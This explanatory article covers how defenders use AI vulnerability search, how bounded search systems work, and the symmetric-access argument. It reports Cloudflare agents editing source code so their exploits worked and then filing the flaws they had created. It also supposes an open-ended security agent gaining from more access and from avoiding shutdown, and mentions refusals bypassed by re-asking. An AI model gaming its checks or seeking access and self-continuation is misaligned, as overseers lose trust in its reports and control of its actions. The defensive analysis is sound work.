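# Defenders running AI vulnerability search against their own systems

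## Vulnerabilities, red teams and bounded search systems

AI vulnerability search uses AI systems, today mostly large language models, to find security weaknesses in software, networks and organisations. Attackers can use it to look for a way in, but defenders can use it first on their own systems and repair the weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released tools for this defensive use in 2026, and some large firms, including the network company Cloudflare, built their own. It remains disputed whether a defender who searches this way removes the advantage of an attacker who adapts and has equally good search tools.

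### One flaw, from mistake to fix

A gym might let members change the e-mail address on their account through a web form. The form sends the server a member number and a new address. The server checks that the sender has logged in, but not that the member number belongs to the sender. Anyone with an account can therefore change anyone else's address.

This is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning a mistake in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not intend to allow. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of such flaws, says in *Vulnerability* that the test is whether someone can violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". The gym never wrote down a rule against changing a stranger's address, but the rule was implicit. The mistake is also very ordinary. Security specialists classify it as broken access control, the failure to enforce what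 each user may do, which ranks first in the 2025 list of web application risks summarised in eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Here it could be a short script that submits the form once for every member number, each time with the attacker's own address, and then asks the site for password-reset links. The flaw is a zero-day as long as neither the gym nor the firm that wrote its software knows about it, even if an attacker has known for years.

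Suppose the gym hires a red team, meaning people or systems that attack an organisation with its permission, to find weaknesses. A tester opens two accounts, logs in to one and changes the address on the other. Her report goes to triage, where someone at the software firm repeats her steps to see whether the flaw is real, works out how serious it is, and checks whether anybody has reported it before. A programmer then writes a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch needs only one line of code, which compares the member number with the login.

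Even a patch this small can go wrong. Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warn against "patching the exploit", which blocks one way of using a flaw but leaves the flaw in place. If the programmer limited the form to ten changes a minute, the script above would run much more slowly, but a patient attacker would still get every account. A correct patch also has to be installed before it protects a gym, and if the firm sold its software to three hundred gyms, that means three hundred installations.

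### Searching before language models

The oldest way to find the gym's flaw is to have a person read the code and look for ways to attack it. A good reviewer catches the flaw quickly because she knows what the form is for and who should be using it. But large codebases have millions of lines, and reviewing that much code by hand is slow and expensive.

Static analysis automates some of the code reading. A program checks the code, without running it, against a list of rules such as "flag every form that changes an account without first calling the permission check". This works well on flaws that sit in one place and follow a recognisable pattern. But somebody has to write the rules, and looser rules produce more false alarms. CSET's analysts say that some of the hardest flaws to find automatically are those in business logic and those that depend on a long series of steps between components.

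Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It requires no understanding of the code, and it has been very effective at finding memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. A fuzzer that looks for crashes is useless against the gym's form, because the form does exactly what its programmer wrote and never crashes.

Fuzzing can also miss memory errors, which are its home ground. A good example is a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe in detail. FFmpeg divides each frame of a certain kind of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which block of pixels. It fills the empty table with the number 65,535, meaning "no slice yet". Nothing caps the number of slices,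 however, so a frame with 65,536 of them contains a real slice whose number is 65,535. FFmpeg then takes an empty position for a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory. Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that varies ordinary files at random has little chance of producing 65,536. The flaw sat there for sixteen years, in one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, until Anthropic's model found it. (Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical, and think it would be hard to exploit.)

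A reader of the code can notice the clash of numbers without ever having seen such a file, and a language model adds roughly this ability. It can guess what the code is supposed to do, look for a case where the code does something else, and construct the input that would trigger that case. CSET's analysts point out that most new flaws are variants of familiar patterns, which suits a system that has learned from many examples. They also stress that no model can get around a theorem of computer science, which rules out a general procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property, such as freedom from exploitable flaws.

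Models can also operate the older tools. In February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a set of debuggers and fuzzers with no special instructions, and the model found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code. CSET's analysts expected this combination to be the main approach, and thought the limits of the old tools would carry over to the AI using them. However, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the company connected a static analyser to its search agents, but over a month they never used it and instead read the code and ran it.

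### The steps of an AI search

In May 2026 Anthropic offered security teams at qualifying customers the tools it had used in Project Glasswing, its programme for searching important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then withholding from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the package consists of skills (written instructions for repeated jobs), a threat model builder, and a harness, the surrounding software that maps the code, starts the agents, sorts their findings and helps write the reports. Carlini and colleagues give the fullest account of a simpler set-up that Anthropic's researchers used a month earlier, and Cloudflare's account describes much of what happens at larger scale.

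A search begins with a target and a copy of it. Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. A company with hundreds of systems also has to work out what there is to search, which takes effort. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the company's search of its own systems, which starts with an inventory that connects each exposed service to its code and the team that owns it.

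The next step is the threat model, which describes who might attack, where they could get in and what they would be after. For the gym, it might describe any member with an account using the web forms to get into other members' accounts. Anthropic's builder picks out likely targets in the code and orders the work accordingly. People can still help here because, as Google Cloud argues, source code rarely contains all of a business's unwritten intentions, and the internal documents that might supply them are often out of date or contradictory. The gym's code, for example, would not show whether front-desk staff should be able to change a member's address.

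The harness then divides the work among agents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cloudflare found that an agent on a long audit fills this window after an hour or so and loses the flaws it found earlier, so it gives each agent a narrow job that uses less than a quarter of the window. Anthropic's researchers had the model rank every file from 1 (for example, a list of constants) to 5 (code that handles logins or raw data from the internet), then started one agent per file, beginning with the highest-ranked files. Giving the agents different files also made it less likely that hundreds of them would report the same flaw. Cloudflare assigns agents by type of attack, and lets the agents that survey the code add new types that suit that code.

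Anthropic essentially asked each of its agents to find a vulnerability in the program. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. At the end, it either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with an exploit and reproduction steps. For memory errors, a standard checking tool is used to confirm whether the fault is real. For the gym's site, the agent would need a test copy with two invented members, and would have to show one of them changing the other's address.

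A working exploit is not enough to confirm a flaw. Cloudflare found agents editing the source code to make their exploits work, then reporting the flaws they had created. It now requires an agent to state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw crosses before filing a finding, and the exploit has to run against the unmodified code. A separate agent, which cannot file findings itself, tries to disprove each one. Findings that it cannot disprove are checked again using a different model.

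Comparing every finding with every other to remove duplicates would take work that grows with the square of the number of findings. Cloudflare instead uses ordinary code to shortlist likely matches, then asks an agent only whether one fix would close several of them. Of the 13,841 findings in its shared pool, 5,442 were duplicates.

Anthropic's researchers passed each vulnerability report to a final agent, which judged whether the flaw was real and interesting. This step filtered out technically valid flaws that would affect almost nobody. Cloudflare's system drafts a patch along with a test that must fail before the change and pass after it. A person reviews the result before it goes into the product.

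OpenAI's equivalent is Codex Security, which entered research preview in March, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026). Its steps are similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's user guide, *Codex Security*, describes a threat model that the customer can edit, an attempt to reproduce each suspected flaw in isolation, and a proposed patch for people to review. It also states that the system relies on the model's reasoning and tool use, not on fuzzing. For its own systems, OpenAI has built a longer loop, the "Defense Factory", which also finds an owner for each flaw and retests the fix after deployment.

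Google offers CodeMender, a managed service, and *Mantis Skills*, a free set of instructions that work with any coding agent, which Google publishes but does not officially support. *Find and fix software vulnerabilities with CodeMender* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) explains that CodeMender verifies a flaw by building an exploit and running it in an environment the customer controls, then drafts a fix for developers to approve. *Mantis Skills* follows much the same sequence. Its additions include an optional stage that searches a project's history for past vulnerabilities and a later one that tries to combine separate findings into a single multi-step attack.

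### What makes a search system bounded

All of these are bounded search systems, meaning AI systems that look for weaknesses within set limits on their task, targets, permissions and budget.

The task defines what the system must produce, such as a bug report or a statement that it found no flaw, and when it has finished. When one of Cloudflare's agents finds suspicious code outside its assignment, it starts a sibling agent with a precise brief and returns to its own work. The targets are what the system may search, which for Codex Security are the code repositories the customer has connected.

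Permissions govern what the system may do to those targets. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides them into a sandbox, which restricts what an agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask a person first. Codex Security can draft a patch but can't apply one. The layers are separate because an agent may ignore a written instruction, as the documentation for *Mantis Skills* warns, but it can't reach the network from a container that has no connection.

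The budget limits computing time and money. Cloudflare caps the number of tasks per repository, and Codex Security pauses its scans when the customer's funding runs out. What a search finds for a given sum depends partly on luck. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand attempts at OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The attempt that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt it would be. Luck also means that two runs, each a complete search of the same target by the same system, can give different findings.

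A bounded system can still be very capable. OpenAI reports that it expanded its agents' autonomy separately from their permission to make changes, so an agent might investigate flaws all night and still need a person's approval for a consequential change. The limits come from the set-up around the model, so someone could give the same model a far more open assignment.

Suppose the gym did that, and told an agent simply to keep the gym secure. That goal has no fixed list of targets, because the gym's security also depends on the payment company's servers and the private e-mail accounts of the gym's staff. It also has no end point, because there is always another possible attack to rule out. The agent could nearly always pursue the goal better if it had more access and computing power and avoided being switched off. An agent that has to check twelve files and write a report has much less to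 gain from these things, and if it did try to get more access or computing power, the sandbox and the budget should stop it.

The general form of this distinction predates the tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, including the development of new services. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's view, agents are one kind of product among many, and even very high intelligence can take the form of services that perform bounded tasks.

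## The symmetric-access argument, premise by premise

Attackers can also build or obtain search systems. According to the symmetric-access argument, a defender who searches first with equally capable tools leaves the attacker nothing to find. This is the most optimistic view of the outcome, and it has five premises.

1. The defender can run a search at least as capable as the attacker's.
2. The defender runs it first.
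3. Whatever the attacker's search would find, the defender's search finds.
4. The defender closes each flaw before anyone uses it, without opening new ones.
5. The defender's search may look everywhere the attacker can look.

Therefore the attacker gains nothing by searching.

### How the conclusion follows

Any flaw that the attacker's search would find, such as the gym's unchecked e-mail form, lies somewhere the defender may look (premise 5). The defender's search finds it (3) before the attacker's search begins (2). The defender then fixes it before anyone uses it, and the fix adds no new flaw (4). The attacker therefore has no flaw to use.

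Premise 1 doesn't appear in that chain, and premise 5 could be dropped, because premises 2, 3 and 4 are enough. The other two, a capable search and permission to look in the right places, are reasons to believe that the defender will find what the attacker would. They are worth listing because either can fail without the other. For example, a better model doesn't help a gym whose contract forbids it to test the payment company's servers, while an attacker isn't bound by that contract.

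Premise 3 assumes less than it may seem to, because the defender doesn't have to find every flaw. Coverage is the share of all flaws that a search finds, while overlap is the share of the attacker's findings that the defender has also found. Suppose the gym's software contains 100 flaws, of which the attacker would find 10. A defender who finds exactly those 10 has only 10% coverage but 100% overlap, so the attacker gets nothing, even though 90 flaws remain. If another defender finds 90 flaws but misses one of the attacker's 10, coverage is nine times higher, but overlap is only 90%, and the attacker gets in through the missed flaw.

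If D is the set of flaws the defender finds and A is the set the attacker would find, premise 3 is A ⊆ D. This doesn't depend on the total number of flaws.

### An attacker who moves second

An adaptive attacker moves after the defender and chooses where to look. Suppose the firm behind the gym's software sells ten products. It searches nine of them thoroughly and finds 95% of their flaws, but finds only 50% of those in the tenth, an old booking module, for an average of 90.5% across the ten. An attacker who picked a product at random would probably pick a well-searched one, but an adaptive attacker reads the release notes, notices that the booking module has had no security fixes for four years, and starts there.

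So premise 3 has to hold for every search the attacker might run, including one designed around the gaps in the defender's search. The attacker can choose the target, the tool and the moment. Equal tools don't cancel this advantage, because it comes from the order of moves. Under premise 2 the defender goes first, which allows time for repairs but also gives the attacker the last move.

### Four cases

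The argument and all its premises hold in at least one situation, where both sides use the same deterministic tool (one that always gives the same output for the same input) and the software changes only when the defender repairs it. The defender runs the tool, repairs what it reports, and repeats this until the report is empty. An attacker who then runs the same tool on the same code with the same settings also gets an empty report. Even a scanner with three rules protects completely against an attacker who has only those three rules. Repeating the runs matters because if the tool stops after ten findings and the defender repairs those ten without running it again, the attacker's run will begin with the eleventh.

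Premise 3 fails for AI search because its findings vary from run to run. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side does one run, and each run has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other flaws and the other side's run. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The attacker's chance of finding at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. If both sides' tools have only a 10% chance per flaw, the attacker's chance is again about 61%, because 0.1 × 0.9 is also 9%. At 50% per flaw, it is about 94%.

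How much extra runs help the defender depends on how hard the flaws are to find. If each run has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw, a second defensive run cuts the attacker's chance of finding one the defender missed from 61% to about 9%. If each run has only a 10% chance, the defender needs 29 runs to the attacker's one to bring the attacker's chance below 5%. Real runs are probably not independent, since a model that notices a flaw once is more likely to notice it again. The two sides' findings therefore overlap more, which makes these figures too pessimistic for the defender. But an attacker can reduce some of that overlap by switching to a different model or giving the same one different instructions.

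In the next case the attacker waits. By March the firm has repaired everything the best current model can find. In June a better model comes out, and the attacker runs it on the same code. Premise 1, which was true in March, is now false even though nobody has changed the software. A newer kind of search likewise found the FFmpeg flaw after years of fuzzing had missed it. The firm can search again in June, which restores premise 1 but puts premise 2 in doubt. Both sides now start with the new model on the same day, but the firm has to work through all its code and repair what it finds, while the attacker can stop at the first useful flaw.

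In the last case, the firm finds the gym's flaw first, writes a correct patch and publishes it. An attacker compares the old version of the software with the new one and finds one added line, which checks the member number against the login. That line largely reveals the flaw, and the attacker can now use it against any of the three hundred gyms that haven't installed the patch. Premise 4 fails, and the attacker has learned where to look from a patch that came out of the defender's own search. Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that customers already take time to install updates, and that large organisations take longer because an update might break the underlying system. He also doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, since patching often takes more testing and a broader understanding of the software.

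The damage in this case depends on who installs the patch. If the firm ran the software on its own servers for all its customers, it could patch every copy at once, and outsiders would have no old and new versions to compare.

### Drexler's version

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler makes a much more ambitious argument for preparing a defence in advance. It starts as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligent AI might have, including software hacking and social manipulation. By Bostrom's definition, which Drexler quotes, an agent has a superpower only if its capabilities "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at a time.

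Drexler distinguishes a superpower from what he calls a supercapability, an ability that is enormous by present standards. An AI that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a supercapability, but it would not have a hacking superpower if everybody else had similar AI and had used it to prepare.

Wide access to strong AI rules out a superpower more or less by definition, but it leaves open how much an ordinary attacker can do with the same tools. Ransomware gangs have never exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, and they still break into hospitals.

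Drexler therefore adds a plan in which superintelligent AI systems hold a design competition before anyone deploys the defences. Red teams work out possible attacks, and blue teams work out what it would take to block them "with an ample margin of safety". The defenders then build security services based on the results, give them more than enough physical and computing resources, and watch for anyone who might be assembling the means for an attack.

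The competition's simulations deliberately favour the attacker qualitatively and the defence quantitatively. The organisers might let a red team use a weapon that nobody is sure would work, while giving the defence "arbitrarily large" advantages in quantity, perhaps a thousand sensors for each of the attacker's drones. Drexler also wants the exploration to come close, at least on paper, to covering every technology that anyone could develop. This is how he would secure something like premise 3, since a later attacker could think of little that the red team had not already considered.

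The preparation is also "unopposed". Drexler assumes that a civilisation with superintelligent-level AI could put vast resources into its defence before any hostile superintelligent agent appeared. The early start and the greater resources both go well beyond symmetric access. A defender with only equal tools can't count on 29 runs to the attacker's one, but Drexler's defender could make thousands. It would also have explored the next generation of attacks before anyone could wait for that generation.

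It's less clear how well the plan applies to software, because Drexler wrote it mainly for physical security. Surveillance can put some limit on how many weapons a hostile group could have built, but it's harder to put a limit on what the group could do with a copied model and rented computers. Greater resources don't help much with the three hundred gyms either, because the delay there comes from people who haven't installed a patch. Drexler calls the plan an abstract sketch and says it raises more questions than it can explore.

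### Outbuilding the attacker, or leaving nothing to find

Drexler has since made the dependence on unequal resources explicit. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he objects to the usual question of whether a technology favours attack or defence, because asking it assumes that both sides deploy the technology on roughly the same scale. He expects that "massive asymmetries will become feasible", so a defensive system with no advantage unit for unit could still win if there were vastly more of it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his position, he imagines rival powers deploying defensive systems together "at scales that make offense pointless", with ways to verify that the systems are defensive.

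In the same summary, Drexler argues for something close to premise 1. He says safety tools can be as capable as the systems they secure, because people needn't trust any single AI involved. People can instead trust an arrangement in which several systems propose solutions and others compete to find fault with them. Cloudflare's use of one agent to disprove another's findings is a small working example.

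Drexler has a more radical proposal for software, which would avoid most of the contest over searching for vulnerabilities. His 2019 report briefly mentions that some operating systems already have mathematically provable security guarantees, which he calls "unhackable". *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* (2024) develops this idea into a proposal. An AI would write code together with a proof that the code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. A small, simple program would then check the proof. A wrong attempt would use computing time but fail the check, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Drexler suggests replacing existing software this way from the bottom up, starting with the operations of the processor.

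If this worked, premise 3 would matter much less. Where a proof rules out a certain kind of flaw, neither side can find one by searching, however many runs it does and however good the next model is, so waiting until June would not help the attacker.

But the proof guarantees only that the software meets its specification, as Drexler acknowledges, and the specification may omit something important. Suppose the gym's specification reads "the form changes the address of the member whose number it receives". The faulty form does that, so the checker would accept a valid proof, and any member could still take over any account. Somebody has to specify that members may change only their own addresses. Drexler thinks AI can help people work out these requirements, and that some of them, such as resisting intrusion, are the same for nearly all software. He also notes that a proof about software assumes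 that the hardware works as intended. An attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption by reading parts of a memory chip so rapidly that bits stored nearby change.

This route was also still rarely used at the end of 2025. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating system kernel, a compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols among the large systems built with proofs, but says that the method was still mostly confined to research projects and that even engineers working on aircraft and medical devices seldom used it. He expects AI to make it mainstream. Until then, defenders will mostly have to search the code they already have for vulnerabilities.

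### Whether defenders get the time

The weakest part of Drexler's 2019 plan is its assumption that defenders can prepare unopposed. He argues that superintelligent-level services can come before superintelligent agents, but this doesn't show that they will, or that the gap would be long enough to build a defence. In the same report, Drexler accepts that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. That makes a long gap harder to believe in, because someone who wanted a hostile agent could start assembling it from those services on the day the defenders started to prepare.

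Early readers of the report raised related doubts. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), liked the idea that superintelligent services could help contain a hostile AI, such as by detecting it early and planning a response. But he thought services that hand plans to people would be less effective than an agent acting for itself, so there would eventually be pressure to build the agent. He knew Drexler disagreed but couldn't see why. McCluskey's *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) singles out military AI as especially risky because of the strong incentive to get ahead of the competition. If several powers are racing to prepare, each one's preparation will face opposition.

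Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single AI could do everything. But he expected unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. He also thought it unwise to rely on the whole world agreeing not to build such agents. If Ngo is right, a defender who sticks to services will satisfy premise 1 only until unified agents overtake them.

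He also argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. If so, a defender's tightly limited search system might lose to an attacker's system without those limits. The objection is weaker against the search systems of 2026, because their limits are placed around the model, and the model itself can be as strong as the attacker's. It would be stronger if the best attacks came to depend on long, open-ended work across many organisations' systems, which those limits prevent.

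*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the gap. It argues that there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level AI research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. The essay discusses a different plan, in which an AI scientist solves AI safety before such agents spread, but that plan needs the same kind of gap as Drexler's.

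Drexler's own forecasts are also hard to reconcile with a quiet period. In a 2018 talk in London, he said that security systems "could someday be both benign and effective" if people took the right measures beforehand. Asked about the greatest threats of the next ten to twenty years, he included the possibility that somebody would release a competent hacking system on the world's computers. On that timetable, the attack could well come before the defence is ready.

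By 2024 Drexler no longer relied on an unopposed start. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* assumes that the great powers will keep competing, and proposes that they plan for a joint switch to defence late in the race, when none of them can be confident of winning. He thinks the switch might take years, or possibly only months. This proposal is more realistic about rivalry, but it depends on an agreement between rivals instead of an early start, and Ngo's doubts about global coordination apply to that agreement as well.

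For software, defenders may not need such an ambitious agreement. A developer with a new model can use it for defense before anyone else gets it, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. This deliberately gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers get something comparable.

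## Who has the search systems, and when

Project Glasswing was meant to make premises 1 and 2 true for a chosen group of defenders. By early 2026 Anthropic had a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It expected other companies to build similar models soon.

### Project Glasswing

At the launch on 7 April 2026, Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All of them could run Claude Mythos Preview on their own and open-source code, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for it. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

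In its May update, Anthropic said it had not released such a model to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Glasswing was meant to give the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage", whereas Premise 1 requires only that defenders be equal to attackers.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting the Mythos model. Anthropic chose members by how much harm an attack on their code could do, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined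 to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Repairing one library can protect everyone who installs the new version, so two hundred members can protect far more than two hundred organisations. But the firm that makes the gym's software, which had three hundred customers, would not have come close to qualifying.

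### From a closed group to an application form

On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as requests to search for vulnerabilities. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public could therefore use the new model for most purposes, but had much less access to its ability to search for flaws.

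The same division was still in place in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to all users, while security teams have to apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program. Since October the program has had three levels of access, one of which includes the Glasswing members. The price has also fallen sharply. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

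OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as code review and vulnerability discovery. Red gives them models trained for security research, including writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations among the conditions. From September, individual members also needed a hardware security key.

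The newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a few approved customers first. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on security work.

A defender's access tier can matter more than its choice of model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates. In OpenAI's tests of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model at the time, completed 95%. The general model it was built on completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members. Teams often need these abilities to prove a flaw is real by exploiting it, but they may not need them just to read their own code for mistakes.

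Some defenders now get the results of a search without direct access to the model. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with a Mythos model through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because customers get findings and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an exploit. OpenAI has approved security companies that use its models on behalf of customers, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that the customers don't get the model itself. This kind of service is probably the most realistic way for the gym's supplier to satisfy premise 1.

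### How long the head start lasts

These schemes only control access to models hosted on the developer's computers. An attacker can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. A rough estimate of defenders' head start is therefore the time open-weight models take to catch up with restricted ones.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

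The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a slightly shorter estimate in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on the main network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their estimates don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

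If open-weight models lagged Mythos Preview by six to seven months, an equivalent would have arrived between early October and early November 2026. This estimate is uncertain because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, and AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

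The head start is also shorter for organisations that joined later. On the same assumption, a launch partner had six or seven months, and an organisation admitted in June had four or five. A security team that applied when the verification programme expanded on 6 October had a month at most.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks that progress in open-weight models has made it pointless to argue about who should get Mythos. He was writing in the week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. He is right that restriction can't keep the capability from attackers for long, but premise 2 doesn't depend on a long delay. A few months may be enough if the defender can search and repair in that time, since the repaired flaws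 will stay repaired when the open-weight model arrives.

Once it arrives, the attacker faces few obstacles. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks. Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but about seventy V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run.

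Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. Some governments may have strong models of their own, and other attackers may get around the safeguards on hosted models. Google reported in May 2026, a month after Glasswing began, that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day. This case doesn't show that the criminals had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but a criminal needs only a model that can find one useful flaw.

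### Whether public models could find the same flaws

The lag is an average over many tasks, so attackers may already have been able to find the particular flaws that Mythos Preview found. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested this on six flaws that Anthropic's work had uncovered. Three were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and three were in FFmpeg, including the clash between a slice number and the marker for "no slice yet".

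The researchers gave each model the file that contained the flaw, or both files in FreeBSD's case, with no description of the flaw or its patch. The model could read and search the code for up to 15 minutes and submit a finding, which a second stage checked. A person then compared the finding with the known flaw. Three models made three attempts at each flaw, for a total of 54.

GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts. It found the FreeBSD flaw all three times and one of the FFmpeg flaws twice. It also found a second FFmpeg flaw while looking for another one in the same file, so it found three of the six flaws in total. The Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw once, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none of the six. None of the three models found the slice-number flaw, the OpenBSD flaw or the Linux flaw.

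The Claude and Kimi results are hard to interpret. David and Gervais call the first model Claude Opus 4.7, but the version code they give for it is dated May 2025, and the one for Kimi matches a release from July 2025. If those codes are correct, these two models were about a year old, and only the GPT-5.5 results are useful evidence of what an attacker could do in 2026.

The security company Aisle had also tried public models on the relevant code for an earlier essay. David and Gervais call the essay a useful check and describe their own experiment as more controlled.

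Tests of this kind make the search easier by starting with the right file, whereas a real attacker has to look through the whole program. If the program has 1,000 files and the attacker tries GPT-5.5 three times on each, the search would cost around $10,000 at the experiment's average of about $3.40 per attempt. Many criminal groups could afford that. But GPT-5.5 submitted 16 candidate flaws in 18 attempts, and at that rate the attacker would get about 2,700 candidates. Unlike the researchers, who already knew which flaw they were looking for, the attacker would have to work out which candidates were real and which were worth using.

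Some flaws are hard to find even with the right file. The Linux file was by far the shortest, at 518 lines, but no model found its flaw, because the harm happens in other parts of the kernel that rely on two settings matching. In the FreeBSD flaw, the relevant code is close together. It copies a block of data into a fixed-size space and lets the sender decide how long the block is.

The experiment also makes the search harder by allowing only three attempts. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would miss it in all three 97% of the time, but would almost certainly find it over a thousand independent attempts. An attacker could also use a flaw that isn't on the researchers' list, and some of the candidates the researchers counted as misses may have been real flaws.

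So for at least the FreeBSD flaw, Glasswing's head start over an attacker who knew where to look was close to zero. Attackers sometimes learn where to look from a published patch. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

### The defenders without access

Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, Glasswing's membership at the time was one-thousandth of that. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

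Defenders outside Glasswing could still search with generally available models. Premise 1 depends on how the defender compares with the attacker, and in June an attacker limited to open-weight models had roughly the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, while an ordinary customer could already use Opus 4.8. Anthropic says many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. A small firm could probably match most criminals that month if it had somebody to set up the search and the model's safeguards didn't interfere. It is more likely to fall short on premise 2, because it may have no security staff and may start searching only after an attack.

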